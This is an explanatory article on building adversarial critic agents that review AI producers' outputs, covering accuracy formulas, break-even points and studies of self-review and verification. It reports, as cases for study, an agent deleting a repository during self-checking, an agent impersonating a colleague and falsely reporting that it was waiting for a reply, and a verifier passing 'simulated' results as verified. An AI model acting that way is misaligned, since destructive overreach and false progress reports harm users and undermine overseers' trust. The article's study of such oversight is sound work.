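# Adversarial critic agents in AI pipelines: how to build them and what they catch

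## What a critic agent is and why it is kept separate

An adversarial critic agent is an instance of an AI model that looks for faults in another agent's answer before that answer goes to the next stage. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often with software tools. It is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers link agents into pipelines where each stage builds on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can spoil every later stage unless a critic catches it, and critics catch only some. The critic may be the same model as the agent it reviews, run separately with different instructions, or a different model.

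The producer is the agent that writes the answer. Papers also call the producer an author, executor, generator or main agent, and the critic a reviewer or verifier.

### One answer through the pipeline

A school arithmetic problem illustrates the parts. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes this answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time: four guests stay away, 12 remain, and 12 times 0.75 makes nine bags, so she spends $18. Suppose this is the producer's draft.

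The critic receives the problem, the draft and a mandate, which is the written instruction on what the critic must look for, what it must show and what it may not do. It returns a finding, which is one objection tied to a place in the answer and to evidence. Here the finding would be that the draft discounts the absent guests twice, since the figure of 0.75 already allows for them. The finding goes to the gate, where the pipeline accepts an answer, returns it for revision, withholds it or passes it to a person. In this case the gate returns the draft, and the producer recalculates and gets the correct answer, 12 bags and $24.

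Google built this loop into Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025, and its *Changelog* (2025) called the critic an "internal peer reviewer". *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the steps. A user sets a task, and Jules writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The critic reviews the patch and its description in a single pass but does not fix anything itself. Jules responds to the objections, and the critic can review each new version until it has no more objections. Typical targets are a patch that passes every test but fails on inputs the tests left out, or one that runs but silently drops a required field.

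In January 2026 Google gave Jules a second critic. When no human is going to approve a plan, this critic reviews it before Jules runs any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer task failures, but gives neither the failure rate nor the method of measurement, so the figure is hard to assess. Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026) reported in October that Google was moving Jules's capabilities into Antigravity, a newer development platform, as it closes Jules. Users had until 11 November to finish open work, according to ryanvale's *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手* (2026), and the service ends on 31 December 2026.

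Some pipelines have explicit rules for when critics can block work. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), two critics read the full history of an agent that runs simulations of atoms. Each can vote "Concern" for a possible problem, such as a failure to inspect the output files, or "Reject" for a definite error. If the combined verdict is to revise, another model summarises the objections. The critics get two turns, and if the verdict is still to revise after that, the system marks the subtask as failed.

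### Counting what the critic does

Suppose a producer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a critic then reviews all of them. The figures are invented.

| | Critic rejects | Critic passes | Critic abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 70 | 2 | 80 |
| All answers | 22 | 75 | 3 | 100 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The five wrong answers it passes are false acceptances. The eight correct answers it rejects are false rejections. These are only 10% of all correct answers but more than a third of the critic's 22 rejections, because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. An abstention means that the critic returned no judgement, either because it failed to run or because it could not decide. Abstentions need their own column because a critic that crashes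 and returns an empty list of findings can look exactly like one that found nothing wrong.

The gate now sends the 22 rejected answers back. Suppose the producer changes 15 of them. Its uptake, or how often it changes its answer in response to a critique, is then 15 in 22. Of the 15 changed answers, nine go from wrong to right (repair), three go from one wrong answer to another (miscorrection), and three go from right to wrong (damage). If the gate lets the abstentions through, the pipeline ends with 80 + 9 − 3 = 86 correct answers.

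Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the same sum as a formula. If A is the producer's accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate,

where the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision repairs (9 of 20) and the harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that it damages (3 of 80). This gives 0.09 − 0.03, the same gain of six points. With a producer that is right 95 times in 100, the same two rates would repair about two answers and damage between three and four, and the review would make things worse.

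### Judges, debates and self-review

A judge is a model that scores work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares several on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, with a separate verdict and supporting evidence for each criterion. The runs are already over, so the verdicts can't improve them. By contrast, the producer uses a critic's findings to revise the work, so they have to be specific enough to act on. The distinction is less clear in practice. Korevec and colleagues cite research on model judges as one of the ideas behind the Jules critic, and any list of findings can be reduced to a score.

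In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers and a judge picks between them, whereas a critic has no answer of its own to defend. Some papers also use "debate" for a looser arrangement in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tested that version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Three copies debating for two rounds got 83.0% right, while taking the most common of nine independent answers, which used the same number of responses, got 88.2%. At least in that experiment, the gain over a single answer seems to have come from having more answers to choose from, not from the debate.

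The practice most similar to using a critic agent is self-review, in which the producer checks its own work, usually in the same conversation where it wrote it and with its earlier assumptions still in view. A critic normally starts in a fresh context, without that conversation or its own earlier reviews. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for coding agents in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. Their critic gets the task and access to the live workspace, where it can run its own checks, but it has no permission to change the work. One of their self-checking cases supports that restriction. An agent instructed to verify its own work deleted a repository to prepare another test, lost part of the deployment setup as a result, and failed a task that it had passed without those instructions.

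Designers differ on how much the critic should see. The reviewer in *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, reads the current document and the stated goal but none of the chat that led to them, whereas the atom-simulation critics read everything. Even with a fresh context, two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, can have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

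### Refuting and certifying

A critic should be useful even if it is no better at the task than the producer, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. One example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. Proving or disproving a claim like this by theory can take real skill. Substituting n = 40 takes none, and it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

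The same formula shows why certifying is harder. It gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a checker that tried only those forty values would have found no faults and passed a false claim. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim, but the value of a "no fault found" result depends on where the critic looked and how hard.

The asymmetry helps only if the critic produces the counterexample, or something close to it, because a vague objection is easy to write but hard to check. Whether language models can exploit the asymmetry is an empirical question. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace the idea that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them to work from 2022, call it a hypothesis, and contrast it with later negative results.

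Evidence for self-correction comes from tasks with explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT logic puzzles, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Having the models recheck their answers removed about 66% of the errors on average, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of puzzles. On broader tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, that rate reached 13.25%.

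SAT is a special case, though, because certifying a solution is also easy when the checker only has to go through a list of conditions. Most work that people want reviewed has no such list. A program has to behave correctly on inputs that nobody wrote down, and a medical summary must include everything that matters. For work like this, a well-supported rejection is strong evidence of a flaw, but a pass is fairly weak evidence that the work is sound.

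### Human precedents

Versions of this role existed long before AI models. In 1587, under Pope Sixtus V, the Catholic Church established the office of Promoter of the Faith, better known as the devil's advocate. The holder, a canon lawyer, argued against making a candidate a saint, looked for weaknesses in the evidence and tried to show that reported miracles were fraudulent. Another official argued the candidate's side, so the procedure was closer to a debate than to a critic stage. Pope John Paul II cut back the office in 1983.

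Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, on the recommendation of a commission of inquiry. The colonel in charge reports to the head of the intelligence directorate, not to the head of the research department, whose conclusions the unit challenges. One holder of the post said in 2008 that the unit's contrary assessments had not often turned out to be right, which is perhaps to be expected of an office that has to object whatever the evidence. In September 2023 the head of the unit wrote twice to senior decision-makers to warn of a possible Hamas attack. They did not act on the warnings before Hamas attacked on 7 October, much as a pipeline might fail to act on a critic agent's correct finding.

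A murder board, a term from the US military, is a panel that looks for technical reasons to reject a proposal before anyone commits to it. Its members know the system under review and the systems that connect to it, and they are expected to voice even slight suspicions. All three institutions give the job of objecting to someone other than the author, although psychologists have found that assigned dissent helps a group less than sincere dissent.

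### Why the producer does not simply check itself

The simplest design has no separate critic. The developer asks the agent that produced the work to review and revise it. Self-Refine (2023) tested this approach by having one model draft an answer, comment on it and rewrite it. The paper reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over single answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no extra training. These results made a second agent seem unnecessary.

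Huang and colleagues found that some of that year's successes had depended on an answer key. In those experiments, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the known solution, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round of self-review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without the key. The wrong options on that test look plausible, and asking the model to find problems seems to push it towards one of them.

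The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions, so the first drop is only eight answers. But all four models in the study scored lower on both tests, and more neutral wording of the request did not produce a gain. When asked to review its own work, GPT-3.5 caught the gift-bag error. But on another problem, where it had correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs $75, the same request led it to report a mistake that was not there. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably identify which of their answers needed changing.

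Self-Refine had a different weakness. One of its tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback step clearly required all of them. When Huang and colleagues moved that requirement into the opening instruction, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% in the published Self-Refine result. A round of self-review then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Improving the producer's instruction takes almost no effort, so it is probably worth trying before adding a critic.

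Results with later models are mixed. Self-review helps on the SAT puzzles, but Zhang tested 28 open-weight models on yes-or-no reading questions and found that it lowered accuracy for 20 of them. Developers have meanwhile used tools, specially trained critics such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, and separate reviewers to supply the judgement that self-review lacks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) makes separate review a rule for coding agents, "The maker should not be the approver", because when one model both generates and judges, its scores can rise while real quality stalls.

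Zhang and colleagues compared self-checking with a separate critic across seven coding models. Left alone, the producers followed only 6 to 14% of their editing steps with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, designs that made the producer check its own work when it tried to finish raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and a separate critic raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. On a set of real software bugs, the best self-checking design gained 6.2 points and the best critic 6.6, but the self-checking design cost about 50% more than having no check, while the critic cost almost nothing extra. The critic for all seven producers was Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the producers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fresh start from the effect of using a second model.

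## Working out whether a critic will help

Zhang's formula compares the rate at which review repairs wrong answers with the rate at which it damages right ones, but it does not separate the critic's part from the producer's. A wrong answer is repaired only if the critic rejects it and the producer then replaces it with a right one. Splitting each rate into rejection and replacement makes it easier to see why a review stage underperforms.

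### The net-gain formula

The sum needs five quantities:

- a is the producer's accuracy before review.
- r is the critic's recall, the share of wrong answers that it rejects.
- ρ (rho) is the chance that a rejected wrong answer ends up right.
- f is the false-rejection rate, the share of right answers that the critic rejects.
- δ (delta) is the chance that a rejected right answer ends up wrong.

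A share 1 − a of all answers is wrong. The critic rejects a fraction r of these, and the producer repairs a fraction ρ of the ones it gets back, so repairs add (1 − a)·r·ρ to accuracy. By the same reasoning, damage subtracts a·f·δ, and

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r·ρ − a·f·δ.

In the invented example of 100 answers, r is 14/20, ρ is 9/14, f is 8/80 and δ is 3/8, which gives the same six-point gain as before. The formula omits miscorrections because replacing one wrong answer with another does not change accuracy.

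Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point, the producer accuracy above which the critic does more harm than good:

break-even accuracy = rρ / (rρ + fδ).

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the repair rate rρ exceed the damage rate fδ multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the producer's accuracy. The multiplier is 3 for a producer that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a review that damages more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it leads to the repair of every error.

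### One hundred olympiad problems

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in every term. The producer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers then reviewed all 100 solutions. One was a second instance of the producer's model. Tanveer calls this self-review, although the reviewer received only the problem and the solution, as a critic would. Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized OpenAI model from a different model family. The weakest was Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that can solve almost none of these problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each solution and wrote a critique, and the producer revised each rejected solution once.

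| | Self-review | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

For self-review, r is 41/48, ρ is 9/41, f is 18/52 and δ is 3/18. The formula gives 0.09 − 0.03, a gain of six points. For the reviewer from the other family, r is only 27/48, but ρ is 12/27 and δ is zero, so the gain is 12 points. Self-review rejected far more of the wrong answers but gained half as much, because the producer repaired fewer of them and damaged three correct answers. Anyone choosing on recall alone would have picked the worse critic for this pipeline.

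Self-review did little damage, more because of the producer than the critic. The producer kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections, and Tanveer notes that all three answers it changed became wrong. Each of these problems has a single correct number, so any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, and δ is simply the fraction of false rejections after which the producer changed its answer. If it had changed its answer every time, δ would have been 1 and accuracy would have fallen to 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%.

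The producer seems to have assessed the objections itself, since it changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that were rejected but only 3 of the 18 right ones. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) similarly found that five models reconsidering their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Telling the producer to comply with every objection would remove this protection against mistaken objections.

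Tanveer presents the study as a pilot, with one producer, one set of problems and one round of revision. The other-family reviewer's 12-point gain over no review is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The six-point gain from self-review could be due to chance (p = 0.146), as could the gap between the two reviewers' final accuracies (p = 0.238). Because of a provider's usage limit, the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which hid the early steps of long ones. Even with the shortened solutions, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews came back empty or unreadable. The pipeline counted these as acceptances, so the model's true recall is probably higher than 56%.

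### Where the break-even point lies

Under self-review, the producer corrected 9 of its 48 wrong answers (18.8%) and changed 3 of its 52 right answers to wrong ones (5.8%). At these rates, self-review breaks even when the producer's starting accuracy is 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.058), or about 76%. For every 100 answers, a producer that starts at 90% accuracy would correct about two of its ten errors and get about five of its 90 right answers wrong, losing roughly three percentage points.

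The 76% break-even point depends heavily on the count of three damaged answers. It would be 91% with one damaged answer and 62% with six. The reviewer from the other family damaged none of 52 answers, so the observed figures give it no break-even point. But that result is also consistent with a true damage rate of almost 6%, which would put its break-even point only a little above 80%.

The break-even points below give an idea of the range. They come from Zhang's counts for models that revised their own answers without a separate critic. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

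| Model and task | Right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers damaged | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained more than 25 points of accuracy, because it started with so few right answers. Llama-3.1-70B fixed its errors at the same rate and spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers, but it lost accuracy because it started above its break-even point, the accuracy at which fixes and new errors cancel out. The same arithmetic may help explain why agent teams in the TeamBench benchmark hurt performance on easy tasks.

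### Whether the rates stay fixed

A break-even point calculated for one producer may not apply to a better one, because r, ρ, f and δ probably don't all stay the same as a rises. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both as producers and as critics on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the producers got stronger, the critics rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted right answers only slightly more often. The fall in r lowers the break-even point, and the small fall in f raises it a little.

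A stronger producer's remaining errors may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three models to check their solutions to the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek's chat model, which was right 94% of the time, repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were right 66% and 70% of the time, repaired 27% and 29% of theirs. Li argues that a strong model makes few arithmetic slips and mostly goes wrong by misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it, which a second look is less likely to fix. But because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so the difference may not be real.

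If both tendencies hold, self-review in Tanveer's pipeline could start doing harm before the producer reaches 76%. A stronger producer might also be better at ignoring bad objections, which would push the figure up. The 76% figure shouldn't serve as a threshold for other pipelines, but it is a reason to measure again after every change of producer.

Reitich tested whether measured rates predict results on new tasks, in experiments where one model solved arithmetic problems while shown another model's worked solution. When the new problems had the same mix of difficulty levels as the old ones, the predicted accuracy was off by less than one percentage point on average. When the new mix consisted of a single level, the average error grew to about seven points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to under four. A developer who measures a critic on a convenient sample of easy cases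 can therefore badly misjudge its effect on the real workload.

The rates also depend on each model's role. Llama 3.2's rate fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it was shown Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was shown Llama's.

Measuring the rates requires a record of whether each answer was right before and after review, not just the totals. Reitich reexamined the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which one round of self-review left eight fewer right answers out of 200. That drop is equally consistent with a review that repaired nothing and damaged eight right answers and one that repaired all nine initial errors and damaged 17 right answers. The two cases call for different remedies, because the critic in the second would be excellent at getting errors fixed and would mainly need to object less often to right answers.

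Formatting can also distort the count. If the grading software cannot find the final answer in a draft but can find it in the revision, the change looks like a repair even when the reasoning is the same. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these formatting changes from substantive ones in small and mid-sized models. The substantive changes had a small, stable effect, and formatting accounted for almost all of the swing between apparent gains and losses.

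### When most revisions are wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) present the most discouraging evidence on revision in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, using either debates between three copies of a model or self-review. In all 14 combinations they analysed, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. They call a change of answer "detection" and argue that adding agents, rounds or review passes can't raise expected accuracy while most changed answers end up wrong.

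That conclusion doesn't follow, because the percentage only measures how many changed answers end up wrong, while accuracy also depends on how many were right before the change. If a producer turns ten wrong answers into eight other wrong answers and two right ones, 80% of its changes end up wrong, but it still gains two right answers. In the debates on AIME, a US mathematics competition, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended up wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that voting among the copies may explain at least part of such gains, but accuracy also rose in Tanveer's pipeline, which has no voting. With the reviewer from the other family, half of the 24 changed answers ended up wrong, and accuracy rose by 12 points because all 24 had been wrong to begin with.

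The number of right answers that become wrong matters most, and Nilayam and colleagues' figures for this conflict. They report that under 2% of all changes went from right to wrong. But Llama-3.2-1B, their smallest model, fell from 42% to 33% on GSM8K during debate. It changed its answer 426 times, and about 27 of those changes ended up right. If under 2% of the changes had gone from right to wrong, the model would have lost at most eight right answers, and its accuracy should have risen.

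Voting could distort the totals in a debate, but the self-review results have the same problem. Llama-3.2-1B made 159 changes in self-review, and about 18 were repairs. The 2% figure would mean at most three damaged answers, yet accuracy fell by ten points. Unreadable answers can't explain the whole fall, because the paper reports that they stayed below 6%. Damage must have been much more common than the paper states, at least for this model, and the headline range of 53% to 94% combines it with harmless miscorrections.

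The experiments also ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Nilayam and colleagues switched it off in Gemini to match the OpenAI models. Current models normally use it and may well repair more of their errors. In Zhang's study, a DeepSeek model trained to reason this way repaired 48% of its errors on GSM8K, though with different questions and instructions.

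The paper does support the claim that ρ is often low, and Tao and colleagues test this more cleanly. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whether each of their answers was right or wrong, and nothing else. This feedback is what a critic with perfect recall and no false rejections would provide if it gave no reasons. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers but repaired only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones. The questions had four options, so a model that dropped its first answer and guessed among the other three would have repaired 33%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5%, which still left about two thirds of its errors. A critic's finding is more useful to the producer if it supplies a fact the producer lacked than if it gives only a verdict.

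### Withholding the answer instead

The gate can also withhold a rejected answer instead of sending it back to the producer. The producer then doesn't get a second attempt, so ρ and δ drop out of the sum. Accuracy alone is no longer enough to judge whether the critic helps, because some questions go unanswered and the developer has to decide how to value a missing answer relative to a wrong one.

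Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L stands for the harm it does. Withholding then changes the average value per question by

(1 − a)·r·L − a·f.

A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −L, and a withheld answer is worth 0. If the pipeline withholds the answers the critic rejects, each rejected wrong answer avoids a loss of L and each rejected right answer loses 1, so a higher L can turn a net loss into a gain. If the pipeline revises rejected answers instead, the change in value is (1 + L) times the change in accuracy, because each repair removes a wrong answer and adds a right one. A higher L then makes a good revision stage more valuable and a bad one more harmful, but doesn't change the break-even point.

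Tanveer's counts give these totals for the 100 problems:

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 52 | 4 | −92 |
| Self-review, revise | 58 | 16 | −68 |
| Other family, revise | 64 | 28 | −44 |
| Self-review, withhold | 34 | 27 | 13 |
| Other family, withhold | 51 | 30 | −12 |

If wrong answers do no harm, revising with the other-family reviewer is best. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, withholding whatever self-review rejects is best. Self-review is a poor guide to revision, but it accepts only 7 of the 48 wrong answers, while the other-family reviewer accepts 21. Self-review becomes the better of the two for withholding once L exceeds about 1.2.

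The drawback is that self-review withholds 59 of 100 answers, including 18 that were right. The table scores a withheld answer as zero, but if a person has to deal with each one, that work should be subtracted from the score. At L = 3, self-review's 25-point lead over the other reviewer disappears if the deduction for each withheld answer is more than about 0.8 points, where a right answer earns 1.

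A gate can also discard a rejected answer and have the producer try again until the critic accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with enough attempts, accuracy should approach the share of accepted answers that are right. In the paper's tests of 37 models, models gained most from a critic of another family and least from checking their own answers. Self-review again does better in Tanveer's data, where 34 of the 41 answers it accepted were right (83%), compared with 51 of 72 (71%) for the other family, but the 71% is probably too low because Tanveer counted abstentions as acceptances. The share of accepted answers that are right also overestimates accuracy on problems beyond the producer's ability, because new attempts only produce more wrong answers until the critic accepts one.

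### The cost of an extra correct answer

A critic that raises accuracy may still not be worth its price. The simplest measure is

cost per extra correct answer = extra cost per question / gain in accuracy.

Tanveer counted tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. The producer used 668 tokens per problem without review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with the other-family reviewer. Self-review therefore took about 25,600 tokens per extra correct answer and the other-family reviewer about 23,700, but the other-family reviewer added twice as many correct answers. The weak reviewer doubled token use to 1,353 without changing any final answers. Models differ in price per token, so a developer should make this comparison in money.

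The number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer rises steeply near the break-even point. With self-review's rates and a producer that is right 70% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.6 points. If the extra tokens per question stayed the same, each additional correct answer would take about 97,000 extra tokens, nearly four times as many as with a producer that is right 52% of the time.

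Zhang proposes a fuller version of the sum, with a term for computing and a separate weight for damage. The weight makes sense when damage is worse than an uncorrected error, such as when a revision breaks software people already rely on. Counting damage double lowers the break-even point for self-review in Tanveer's pipeline from 76% to 62%. Zhang's experiments weigh repair and damage equally and set the computing term to zero.

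Reviewing only some of the answers can reduce both cost and damage. Zhang trained small statistical models to predict whether a revision would help, using signs such as the producer's confidence in its first answer. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only the selected ones. On a test of causal reasoning, however, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer and stayed at 56.1% with selection. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. A developer who tries selective review should compare it with reviewing every answer as well as with reviewing none, because a selector can avoid damage by blocking every revision, including the useful ones.

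## What to instruct the critic to look for

The critic's instructions affect both what share of errors it catches and how often it rejects correct work. "Find any problems" is a poor instruction because it leaves the critic to decide what counts as a problem and where to look. For an answer that draws a conclusion from evidence, the instructions can name three possible flaws to test for, each with its own procedure: evidence is missing or ignored, an inference goes further than the evidence allows, or another explanation fits the facts as well.

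### Missing evidence

To test this charge, the critic needs the record, meaning everything the producer read, ran and received while it worked. It then takes three steps:

1. List the claims that the conclusion depends on.
2. Next to each claim, write down what supports it: a line in a log, a passage in a source, a calculation, or nothing.
3. Search the rest of the record for anything that contradicts a claim and that the answer leaves out.

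Having the critic search the record for evidence against a conclusion is worthwhile because agents often ignore evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions that took many steps to answer. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

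Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A critic that listed the claim "Alex has been asked" and looked for the message would have found it in the wrong person's chat.

By the study's estimate, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, more than any other safeguard considered. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so the estimate is a judgment based on the records. A Claude model did the annotation, and the study has no measure of its agreement with human annotators. The study covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain many apparent contradictions that agents were right to ignore, so the 72% can't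 show how many false alarms a search would raise. The errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, which is a reason to search the whole record and not just the last few steps.

Marking what supports each claim is hard because a plausible claim doesn't seem to need support. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compares a web-browsing agent's claims with screenshots of what it saw. One of the paper's human annotators had at first credited an agent for listing the services at some UPS pick-up points, because the services sounded normal, but no screenshot showed them. The same annotator trusted a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions, because the agent had set the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

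The critic also needs a rule for claims that something does not exist. Rosset and colleagues accept "no online booking available" if none of the pages shows a booking option and there is no general reason to expect one. They reject the claim if the agent did not look at something it needed to see.

### Unsupported leaps

For each inference, the critic writes down the starting facts and the conclusion, then names the premise that connects them. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent asked to find the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference looked only at the Central Division. Its answer depends on the premise that no team in the Pacific Division, the other half of the conference, ranks higher. If the critic's finding names this premise, the producer also knows which page to open.

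Every argument leaves some premises unstated, so a critic that objected to all of them would never pass anything. The critic should report a missing premise only if the conclusion would fail if the premise were false and there is a real reason to doubt it.

In programming and mathematics, the critic can often show the fault directly, by giving an input that makes the program fail or pointing to the first invalid step in a proof. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) instruct their mathematics verifier to identify the first incorrect step and give an alternative derivation from there. The verifier must show its own working whenever it confirms or denies the answer.

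Models often claim that code has bad logic without demonstrating the flaw. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs. They classified the reasons the models gave in 4,190 rejections of correct code. In about 48% of these, the model claimed a general flaw in the logic, often without a counterexample. In another 14%, it faulted the code for breaking unstated requirements.

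### Alternative explanations

The critic asks what else could have produced the same facts and picks the strongest rival explanation, the one that explains most of them with the fewest extra assumptions. It then looks for an observation that the two explanations predict differently. If the record contains that observation, the critic checks it; otherwise, it proposes the observation as a test someone could carry out.

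In a simple case from *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a program returned 21 for a counting problem and a formula gave 45. Either the formula had overcounted or the program had missed valid cases. The problem's text allowed leading zeros, which the program had excluded, so the reviewer concluded that 45 was correct.

A rival answer is worth reporting only if it fits the facts at least as well as the original and some observation could distinguish the two. Some prompts require a rival even when none meets this standard. For factual questions, Keramati and colleagues instruct the agent that reviews an answer to argue for the best-supported alternative. If the original answer is right, the agent has to defend a wrong one. That can work in a debate, but a critic with this instruction would dispute every correct answer.

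### The form of a finding

A finding should let the producer locate the fault, check it and know when it has been fixed. That takes five parts:

- the place in the answer
- the claim under challenge, quoted exactly, so that the critic can't object to something the answer never stated
- the evidence against it
- the severity
- what would resolve it, such as a calculation, a source or a change of wording

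The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research projects carried out by AI agents and must support every issue with a log line, a file name, a code identifier or an exact number. On 50 projects that experts had also labelled, it found 80.7% of the failure patterns the experts had found, compared with 63.5% for a model that read only the transcript in a single call. Its reports also matched the experts' labels more often (85.4% against 70.2%). The judge also had the code, the data and a detailed rubric, so the improvement can't all be credited to the evidence rule, but the rule at least did not fill the reports with false findings.

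Severity labels are less reliable. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a critic that used a different model from the producer marked 70.0% of its correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of its mistaken ones. With the same model in both roles, the figures were 54.5% and 28.2%. Some of the "mistaken" findings may be real, because the scoring counted correct reports of pre-existing defects as errors. Defining severity by consequences may help. A finding is high if it would change the conclusion, medium if it would change only a stated fact, and low otherwise. A gate can then ignore low findings without anyone having to interpret words like "major".

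### A worked example

Suppose a software company wants to know whether its tutorial persuades customers to renew. The producer has these invented figures for 1,000 customers:

| Renewals | Watched the tutorial | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | 272 of 320 (85%) | 102 of 120 (85%) |
| Personal plan | 32 of 80 (40%) | 168 of 480 (35%) |
| All customers | 304 of 400 (76%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |

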